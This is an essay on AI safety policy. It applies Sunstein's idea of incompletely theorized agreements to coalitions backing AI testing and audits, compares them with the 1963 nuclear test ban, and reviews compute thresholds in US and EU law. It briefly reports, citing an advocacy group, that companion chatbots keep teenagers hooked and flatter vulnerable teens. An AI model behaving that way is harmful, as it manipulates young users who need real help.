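# Agreeing on AI safety measures while disagreeing on their purpose

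## What an incompletely theorized agreement is, and who backs AI safety measures for what reason

AI safety measures are rules and practices for keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. A law may require tests before an AI model is released, impose duties on companies that train models above a certain size, or require companies to tell an authority when something goes wrong. People support such measures for different purposes. Some want to prevent a catastrophe, some to reduce the injuries that AI already causes, and some to keep their country ahead of its rivals. When these people back the same rule, they have what legal theorists call an incompletely theorized agreement, which is agreement on what to do without agreement on the deeper reason for doing it.

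One such rule is mandatory independent testing, in which someone other than the developer examines an AI system and the developer may not refuse. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for this testing for the most powerful models because they could help someone make a bioweapon or mount a sophisticated cyberattack. Sexton argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that a model that fails its review should stay off the market too.

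Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns to protect children online, is instead concerned about companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. In its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026), the group argues that too many of these chatbots keep teenagers hooked and flatter vulnerable teenagers when they need real help. It wants independent audits because the companies "cannot be trusted to grade their own homework."

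Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, support testing because of competition with China and other rivals. They expect the nation that best understands its most advanced systems to be best able to deploy them widely, and they doubt that businesses or the armed forces will adopt AI in earnest until they trust it. They want the government's AI testers to get more money and the president to survey the leading developers every quarter about what their models can do. They don't call for compulsory audits, so their position is less strict than Sexton's or Common Sense Media's.

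A reader could accept any one of these arguments and think the other two wrong. Even so, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and nineteen other organizations, some worried about human extinction and some about children or consumers, jointly asked the US Senate for mandatory, independent audits.

### Agreeing on the rule and leaving out the theory

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, developed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement while thinking about courts. Judges on the same bench disagree about liberty, equality and punishment as sharply as other people do, but they still have to decide cases. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that participants in well-functioning legal systems often agree on a result and a fairly narrow, low-level explanation for it, without trying to settle fundamental principles. If they get stuck on an abstraction, they move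 to something more specific.

Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), a lecture version of the argument, has the plainest example. Many people want the law to protect endangered species, and they can support the same statute for different reasons. Some think that humans owe something to nature as such, some care about stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine.

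To theorize a subject completely, a person must accept both a general theory and the steps that lead from it to a concrete conclusion. Hardly anyone does this, and either the theory or the steps can be missing. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, therefore distinguishes two kinds of agreement.

In an agreement on an abstraction, people share a formula and fight over its applications. They agree that murder is wrong and disagree about abortion. Legislators have set up large regulatory agencies in this way, by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or should leave "a margin of safety," and letting officials who were never party to the deal work out what that means. In an agreement on a particular, people share the application and leave its justification open. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour can seem right to people who have no theory of criminal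 punishment between them. (The 1994 lecture also describes a case in the middle: people may share the principle that government can restrict speech only where there is a clear and present danger, and agree neither on the philosophy behind it nor on what it means for a particular speech by the Ku Klux Klan.)

People who agree that "AI should be safe" agree on an abstraction. Agreement on some specific AI safety measures is also more abstract than it looks. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a ballot measure proposed for California, would have independent auditors check whether companies comply with child-safety rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of the US House introduced in July 2026, also provides for independent audits. According to King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, licensed private organizations would assess whether a very large developer has an adequate framework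 for reducing catastrophic risk. An auditor could do either job well without learning anything useful for the other, so two people who both support "independent audits" may so far agree only on the term.

Sunstein's best example of officials deliberately leaving theory out is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for federal punishments. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserve, but the commissioners disagreed on the ranking. Others urged it to set sentences by what deters crime, but nobody had evidence linking fine variations in punishment to prevention. The commissioners reached agreement by using typical past sentences as their main guide and giving low-level reasons where they departed from them. Sunstein concedes that past practice may have carried ignorance or prejudice. Without a stated purpose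 for the guidelines, there is also no way to tell whether the sentences are too long, a problem that will matter for AI.

Even so, Sunstein gives seven reasons in the lecture for valuing such agreements. They let people who could never agree on principles settle a case. They help people live together and show one another respect, since nobody needlessly attacks anyone's deepest commitments. They avoid relying on a single theory, which could not cover the variety of human values well. The losing side loses one decision but keeps its larger view, which may prevail another time. The agreements also leave the law open to new facts and moral change. People with little time can reach them. Finally, they suit a system that has to treat old decisions as fixed.

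Not all of these points apply to AI policy. The point about old decisions matters little to a legislature writing its first AI statute. The point about time applies fairly well. Sexton notes that developers release new frontier models every few months, while a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Openness to new facts is very useful in a field that changes so fast.

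But Sunstein draws a line between courts and elected bodies that cuts the other way. Judges have no democratic mandate for grand theories and ought to be shy of them, whereas in democratic politics there is no taboo on saying what one thinks is good or right; the New Deal and the women's movement both ran on large theories. Most AI safety measures come from legislatures and executives. In a court, silence about deep purposes is partly a duty. In a legislature it is a tactic, or perhaps just a habit. (Some legal theorists reject the approach even for courts, among them Ronald Dworkin, who objected that legal reasoning cannot do without theory in the end.)

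### Consensus, bargains and bootleggers

People with different outlooks can also come to support the same rule in other ways, and how they came to support it affects how long they will continue to.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which religious believers, atheists, Kantians and utilitarians all accept the same basic principles of justice, and each group finds support for them in its own outlook. Sunstein treats this as related to his own idea, but he was interested in how people who disagree about abstractions can agree on particulars, while Rawls was more interested in the reverse. Rawls also wanted citizens to hold the shared principles as a matter of conscience, so that a group would still honor them after it gained the power to do otherwise. The backers of an AI testing rule have not promised each other that they would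 keep supporting it if they gained the power to drop it.

In a bargain, each side accepts something it does not want in order to get something it does. Sunstein noted that judges may also bargain over how much theory goes into an opinion, but he left the subject for others. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, may be an example of a bargain. It would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical safety incidents, according to *What They're Saying*, a press release that collects praise for the bill. It would also override state safeguards, which ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* singles out as controversial. The sponsors present this as a benefit because it would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national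 rules for advanced AI*. Someone who wants audits and someone who wants to be rid of state laws might both support the bill, each accepting a part they dislike. In an incompletely theorized agreement, by contrast, each party would still accept the measure if it were offered by itself, which gives a rough test for telling the two apart.

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 for a less innocent alliance. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought the trade immoral, and their support made the laws respectable. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because they had Sunday's customers to themselves. But bootleggers profit only as long as the Baptists fail to stop people drinking. By contrast, people who support AI safety measures to prevent catastrophes don't need chatbots to keep harming children.

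People dispute whether AI policy has its bootleggers. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media (2026) announced joint support for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which merged two competing ballot initiatives. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other safety groups objected that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. If they were right, OpenAI stood to gain from a rule that parents would support for their children's sake. But a company can also believe in a rule it gains from, and outsiders can seldom tell how much each motive matters.

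### A proposal for AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). At the time, researchers who worried about AI seemed to have split into a near-term community, concerned with problems such as algorithmic bias and facial recognition, and a long-term community, concerned with what far more capable systems might do. Stix and Maas suspected that people overstated the distance, but argued that even if the gap is real, the two sides can work together on selected policies while each keeps its own outlook. They set two conditions for this. The disagreement has to be too intractable to wait out, and there has to be an urgent practical need to act.

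They hoped mainly to be more effective. Lawmakers would hear one request from two communities instead of two rival requests, and the communities wouldn't first have to convert each other or agree on whose problem was more pressing.

The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures, but it angered researchers on present harms, who thought it dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded the damage the industry was already doing. Both groups were suspicious of the industry, but whether they agreed still depended on the measure proposed.

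Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace much of the quarrel to disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control, and more of it to values. The long-term researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the near-term researchers put first those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues stress that these are stereotypes and that real opinions vary along many lines. They also find a good deal of common ground, including a belief that technology companies do not take responsibility seriously and support for many of the same policy proposals.

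AI is an odd fit for Sunstein's model because the parties disagree about a factual question, whether AI systems will escape control. Evidence could settle much of that question, whereas no discovery will settle whether humans have duties to nature as such. One party to an agreement might then find that it no longer had a reason to support the agreed measure, or that its reason had become so strong that the measure seemed too weak.

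Stix and Maas named three limits of such agreements. An agreement is brittle, since the parties may share little besides support for the measure itself. It is also a stopgap that lets the parties act now, though they still need to debate their disagreement eventually. Finally, it can be vague, because wording loose enough for everyone to sign may not commit anyone to much, as with the two sorts of "independent audit."

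Stix and Maas also wanted researchers to unite because continued quarreling might let other ways of talking about AI win, in particular the framing of AI as an arms race between nations. That framing has since gained a lot of ground. *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, starts from the premise that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. Some of the people who see a race now back testing too. This is awkward for the proposal, because they have joined an alliance that Stix and Maas wanted partly as a defense against arms-race thinking.

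### Three aims, and what the companies want

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control. People who aim to prevent it differ a good deal. Rinehart (2024), a critic who would rather press ahead with AI, describes about a dozen conversations with them in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*. Nearly all were motivated by existential risk, meaning outcomes such as human extinction, and most had definite dates in mind for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Sexton's argument in *Check Before Launch* doesn't depend on such a forecast. It focuses on people misusing a model, and Sexton grants that the catastrophes were still theoretical in August 2026, though the capabilities, especially for cyberattacks, were already real.

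Present harms are injuries that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud or harm to children. Testing for these harms follows the model of consumer protection. In May 2026, Common Sense Media launched a Youth AI Safety Institute to test the products children use and publish the results. More than half of American teenagers regularly chat with AI companions, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Duffy, reporting for CNN, compares the institute to the independent crash tests that have pushed carmakers to make safety changes since the 1990s, and mentions that the institute has industry backing.

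National competitiveness, a country's economic and military position in AI relative to its rivals, used to be an argument against testing. Under President Biden, developers had to share test results with the federal government. According to the James Madison Institute, President Trump called this one of his predecessor's most "radical practices" and thought it might cause the country to lose its lead over China. Advocates of testing also argued in terms of competitiveness. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, argued that tests cost too little, compared with training a model, to slow anybody down.

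By May 2026 Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the old division between "doomers" who wanted tests and "accelerationists" who did not was ending, though they found the administration's signals inconsistent. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, wanted to strengthen the government's AI testing center as part of staying ahead of foreign adversaries (*AFPI Releases New Issue Brief on Strengthening AI Readiness Across Federal Government*). The James Madison Institute still opposed government review of models before release.

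Many people hold more than one of these aims. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends extending the American lead to give the country more time and leverage to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research. Others try not to choose. ARI's *Ten Principles for AI Policy* urges policymakers to suspend judgment on which forecast is right and to write policies that can work in various scenarios.

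Forecasts about AI differ wildly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) describes some people who expect AI to do all human cognitive work soon and others who will not take the idea seriously, all of them discussing "AI policy." In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, uses this disagreement to promote verification by arguing that nobody can yet measure how fast AI is moving, however fast or slow they think it should move. The writer is, more or less deliberately, offering an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people can support verification without agreeing on how fast AI should move.

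The companies have their own reasons for backing safety measures. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and Sexton says a company can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the accord by saying, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke of public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

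A company might want auditors only because trust brings customers, and it would then do best with auditors who reassure. Sexton sees this danger in any scheme where AI companies pay the private organizations that check them. Bristow and colleagues point out that even talk of extinction can be valuable to companies. People still disagreed about what the White House accord amounted to after it was signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed it but called it only "a start." David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done.

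### Tests, thresholds and reports

An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or write prompts meant to get past its safeguards and record how often they work. In an audit, someone other than the developer or user checks whether a system or company meets a stated standard. Auditors may run evals, read internal documents, or both. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models that developers voluntarily submit before release. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million.

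A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Laws so far have typically set the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute is easy to measure, so it serves as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, which is hard to measure. A developer can also estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model yet to test.

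The threshold suits people who fear catastrophe, because it covers the largest models. It also suits people who fear falling behind China, because it doesn't cover small companies. It does much less for people worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm, since a smaller model can do that too.

An incident report is a notice to an authority or a database that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. People who want to prevent catastrophes may find the near misses most valuable, as warnings of something worse. For those who want to reduce present harms, the reports are evidence about real victims. An official worried about rival countries may care mostly about stolen models and foreign hackers, and may want the reports kept secret, which conflicts with the aims of anyone who wants the public to read them.

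### What would count as success

A success criterion is the observable result a party would use to judge whether a measure worked. One measure can have several success criteria, and it may meet some but not others.

Whether CAISI's work succeeds depends on the purpose it is judged by. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the plan directs the center to evaluate Chinese models and removes misinformation and diversity from the government's framework for AI risks. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyberattack capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. CAISI therefore meets the criterion of having a working program that monitors rivals. A second criterion is whether federal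 agencies buy or refuse software because of the findings, which outsiders cannot judge because the public record does not yet show how agencies use them. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* contains a third, that testers should cover data privacy and the integrity of information as well as national security, and by that standard even flawless cybersecurity tests would leave out much of what matters.

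Or suppose a mandatory pre-release test has run for two years and every model has passed. A company could call that a success because customers now trust its product. An official who wanted American models on the market quickly could also call it a success. Sexton would have to ask whether the test could catch a dangerous model. Common Sense Media would learn nothing from the result unless the testers had talked to the chatbots the way an unhappy fourteen-year-old does.

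## An older agreement with a known outcome: the 1963 nuclear test ban

Most AI safety measures are too new for anyone to know how they turned out. The outcome of the 1963 nuclear test ban is known, and its supporters also wanted different things from it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It is called the Partial or Limited Test Ban Treaty because it did not ban underground tests.

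Article I of the treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders (FCDO, 1964). Signatories could otherwise test underground as often as they liked. In *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) told Americans the day after the talks ended that the treaty would not reduce stockpiles, halt production or restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war.

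The negotiators had spent years trying to ban every test. Instruments could recognize an explosion in the air from far away, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the bargaining through declassified documents. By early 1963 the United States was asking for eight to ten inspections a year and Kennedy would have settled for five, while the Soviets would accept only two or three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the inspectors would be spies. Earlier American demands had been higher, partly because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, a mistake that took years to come out because the work was so secret. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground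 tests and banned all others, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

### Who wanted the treaty, and why

Fear of radioactive fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific landed on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. In 1959, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States. The campaign group SANE had already warned that the tests would cause thousands of babies to be malformed, and Time's *The Atom* quotes its appeal to stop contaminating "the milk children drink."

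Other supporters wanted to stop the arms race. President Eisenhower complained in 1958 that the case for more testing "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future," and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, later pressed Kennedy to reach out to Khrushchev for the same reason. The preamble of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963) names general and complete disarmament as the signatories' "principal aim," although nothing in the articles would bring it about. It also mentions contamination of the environment, which the articles do address.

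Kennedy was especially worried about new nuclear powers, China most of all. Only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1961, but in March 1963 he said that 15, 20 or 25 might have one in the 1970s. The Soviets had similar worries about West Germany and also wanted to isolate China, with which they were quarreling. Burr and Montford show that analysts at the government's arms control agency were less hopeful than Kennedy. The analysts did not expect a test ban to do much to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons, though they thought it would make other steps to stop them easier.

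Some officials wanted the ban to keep the United States ahead of the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, advised Kennedy in 1962 that even a complete ban would probably favor the United States, which already led in small, powerful warheads. He later made a similar case to the Senate for the limited treaty. The journalist I. F. Stone, in The New York Review of Books (1970), quotes his testimony that confining the Soviets to underground tests, which were harder and more expensive, would "prolong the duration of our technological superiority."

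The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, shared McNamara's aim but at first disagreed with his conclusion. In April they told him that only energetic testing in all environments could keep the country ahead, and they opposed the complete ban then being proposed (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1963). In August they accepted the limited treaty. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they asked for "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better detection of foreign tests. They hoped the treaty would further divide China and the Soviet Union, and their main fear was that "euphoria" would make the West less willing to pay for its defense. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles of the Strategic Air Command, opposed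 the treaty because he too cared about American superiority, Time reported.

The administration thus struck a bargain with the Chiefs, who would not have accepted the treaty by itself. One of Kennedy's advisers later said they had charged a "high price." For most of its other supporters, the treaty was closer to an incompletely theorized agreement. Kennedy's televised address gave four separate reasons for the treaty: it could ease tension with the Soviets, reduce fallout, slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and limit the arms race in a way that made the country safer. A listener needed to accept only one of these reasons to support the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

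Some of these aims conflicted. Less fallout suited everyone, but the Chiefs had made more weapons development a condition of their support, and people seeking to end the arms race wanted less of it.

### The results, by each aim

The treaty did very well by the standard of the fallout campaign. According to the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), the average worldwide dose from weapons tests peaked at 0.15 millisieverts in 1963, compared with about 2.2 from natural sources. (The millisievert is a unit for radiation's effect on the body.) The dose from past tests later fell to about 0.005 millisieverts a year. The average yearly dose from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, also fell, from 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 to 0.01 in 1999, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

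Some fallout continued because France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more tests in the atmosphere through 1980, while France held 50 in the South Pacific. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the United Nations radiation committee UNSCEAR, counts 543 atmospheric tests by all countries, so about one in seven came after the treaty. Underground tests also leaked sometimes. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes the 1970 American test Baneberry, which threw up a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet high. Each superpower avoided complaining in public about the other's possible breaches.

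The treaty disappointed those who wanted less testing. From 1953 to 1958 the three signatories together averaged about 38 atmospheric tests a year. In the six and a half years after the treaty, the United States alone announced 210 tests, or roughly 32 a year, and conducted others it did not announce. Stone compared those 210 with 98 American tests in the eighteen years before the treaty and concluded that the total had more than doubled. This exaggerates the increase, because the 98 also include only announced tests. Burr and Montford put the real number at close to 200 by September 1961, before the rush of testing that followed the collapse of a three-year moratorium. American testing still became more frequent, rising from an average of about a dozen tests a year up to September 1961 to at least 30 a year after the treaty.

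The weapons also multiplied and improved. McNamara told the senators that the United States had more than 500 long-range missiles and would have over 1,700 by 1966. Stone argued that underground testing then made it possible to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. He called the treaty a "bonanza for the military." The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, also thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race.

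The treaty's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is less clear. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared for the 1970s. Rhodes partly credits the treaty, because it made testing much more expensive. But India, Pakistan and Israel all signed, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, and all three acquired nuclear weapons anyway. Kennedy's figure is also a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. A month before he gave it, McNamara had advised him that cost and international pressure would probably stop many of the countries that could build a bomb from building one.

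The Joint Chiefs got much of what they had asked for. Underground testing became routine, and until 1993 the government kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume testing in the atmosphere, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. The treaty also deepened the split between the Soviet Union and China. It is less certain whether the treaty prolonged the American lead. The Chiefs expected that the Soviets could eventually catch up in small weapons by testing underground, but that the United States could not catch up in very large ones.

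### Did cleaner air weaken the campaign for a full ban?

Stone thought the treaty had undone the movement behind it. Support for disarmament, in his words, "evaporated rapidly when the treaty was signed." People had feared fallout in their children's milk, and that fear went away once the tests moved underground. The danger of nuclear war remained, but Stone thought it was too vast for most people to feel.

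Stone was a journalist with a strong view of the arms race, and he offered no polls or membership figures to support this claim. Historians' findings are consistent with it but don't prove it. Burr and Montford write that concern over fallout had fostered influential antinuclear activism around the world, which makes it plausible that less fallout meant less activism. They also write that the movement for a test ban "revived" as the Cold War ended, so it must have weakened earlier. But the Vietnam War gave peace campaigners another cause soon after the 1963 treaty, which could explain some of the decline. Countries did not sign a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and the US Senate later declined to ratify it.

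Some pressure for a full ban remained. In 1972 the FAS, an association of American scientists, was still urging one, and Scientific American's *The Great Test-Ban Debate* (1972) argued that the time might be right for one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Calling on the President to Promote Negotiations for a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1973) records a hearing on a resolution in favor of one. In July 1978, according to the National Security Archive, the secretary of state and the head of the arms control agency told President Carter that a full ban was central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. These were scientists, senators and officials, but Stone's claim was about the public. They could have kept asking for a full ban after most parents had stopped worrying about the issue.

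A bigger difficulty for Stone is that a full ban had already failed when public pressure was strong. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), in its internal history, *Comprehensive Test Ban*, blames the failure in 1963 on the dispute over inspecting underground tests. The treaty left that dispute unresolved and gave the laboratories a large underground program to defend. The FAS said in 1972 that much of the opposition to a full ban came from a desire to develop new weapons rather than from fear of Soviet cheating. The loss of public pressure may have made a full ban less likely, but the ban would have faced serious obstacles even without that loss.

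### Why fallout was easier to credit to the treaty

Nuclear explosions leave radioactive isotopes that people can measure in soil, food and air, and scientists know how fast those isotopes decay. UNSCEAR used the reported size of the bombs to estimate that explosions equivalent to about 160 million tons of TNT had produced the debris that spread around the world. It checked this figure against the strontium-90 that had fallen to the ground, which gave 155 million tons, or about 160 million after allowing for decay. Another source of fallout was therefore unlikely, as was another explanation for its decline once the explosions stopped.

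It is a little harder to show that the treaty stopped the explosions. The superpowers had paused their tests from late 1958 without a treaty, and in June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the next to test in the atmosphere. But the earlier pause collapsed in 1961, and the two sides then tested more than 200 weapons in two years. After the treaty, neither tested in the atmosphere again, though both had many more weapons to develop. That makes the treaty a likely cause, even if nobody can prove that a second informal pause would have failed.

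The arms race had too many causes for this kind of reasoning. The administration had set its target of 1,700 missiles in 1961, so the treaty can hardly have caused that buildup, as Stone partly acknowledges. The treaty may also have calmed relations and prevented something worse. To find out, a historian would have to know how many weapons the superpowers would have built without it, and there is no way to measure that. The same difficulty affects any claim to have prevented a catastrophe.

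The test ban raises three questions about AI safety measures whose supporters have different aims. When someone calls a measure a success, whose criterion are they using? Do supporters who get what they wanted keep working with the others? And which of the hoped-for results can anyone measure? Answering this last question can help people avoid judging success only by the result that is easiest to measure.

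## Compute thresholds in American and European law

Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and several American states have used training compute thresholds to decide which AI models need special rules. They had different purposes for those rules, and by the end of 2026 it was doubtful that the thresholds still served every purpose.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute appealed to lawmakers partly because a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test, from the number of chips it will use and how long it will run them. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) points out that compute is also hard to fake. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that nobody has to measure a model again each time someone fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on new examples).

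Compute used to be a good guide to what a model could do. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. More compute meant a larger model trained on more data, and such models were consistently stronger.

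The largest training runs also cost many millions of dollars, so a university or a new company will not cross a threshold by accident.

Anyone who knows two figures can make a rough estimate of training compute. One is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. The rule of thumb is:

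training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

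6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. European law therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while Californian law does not count it as a frontier model at all. (The formula covers only pretraining, so later stages of training have to be added. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.)

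### Reporting, systemic risk and export control

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the federal government about its plans, its protection against theft and the results of its safety tests. The government wanted early warning of models that could threaten national security, and no publicly known model had yet reached that threshold. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. The secretary of commerce could update both thresholds without asking Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

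The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and imposes heavier duties. As Rijo explains, the Act targets general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and it presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the authorities within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks to public health, public security and fundamental rights, so it covers the concerns of people worried about pandemics as well as those worried about discrimination.

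A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many people use it. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states block it.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule meant to keep advanced AI from rivals such as China. It restricted chip exports and required a license to send the weights of certain models to most countries. Weights are the parameters of a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. The license requirement covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if their training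 took 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted closed models weaker than the best model with freely downloadable weights, since a rival could already get a model that good for free. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, and the Commerce Department could have changed the number by regulation. Under Trump, the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, days before companies would have had to comply.

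The two American rules set the same compute threshold, but the executive order used it as a proxy for the danger a model might pose, while the export rule used it as a proxy for what a rival would gain by obtaining the model.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) revived 10²⁶ as a trigger for public disclosure. It covers catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers above the threshold with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing these risks and a transparency report for each model. Developers who meet only the compute threshold must publish a less detailed report.

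An earlier analysis for the California State Assembly proposed a revenue test, at that point set at $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups." The definition of a large frontier developer thus combines a compute threshold chosen because of catastrophic risk with a revenue threshold meant to protect small businesses.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the law the further purpose of producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Companies manage the risks in their own way and disclose what they find, and government bodies can check these disclosures. A group of experts had outlined this approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). On this view, the threshold determines which models the public gets evidence about.

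California's compute threshold is harder to revise than Europe's. Under the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favor compute, or something equally easy to count, over a test of what a model can do.

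New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has the same 10²⁶ threshold and revenue test as California's law, Rijo reports. The state legislature can revise the threshold by amending the act again. The California, New York and Illinois laws are all about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

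On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's statement that "in many cases they used considerably less" and links to a clarification by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the totals include reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever works. California also counts reinforcement learning, so the company's figures can be compared with the legal threshold.

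Kaplan's explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, which has raised models' capabilities more than anything else in recent years. Anthropic did not publish which algorithms it used or how much each contributed, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Without those details, a legislator cannot calculate how far to lower a threshold to offset the progress.

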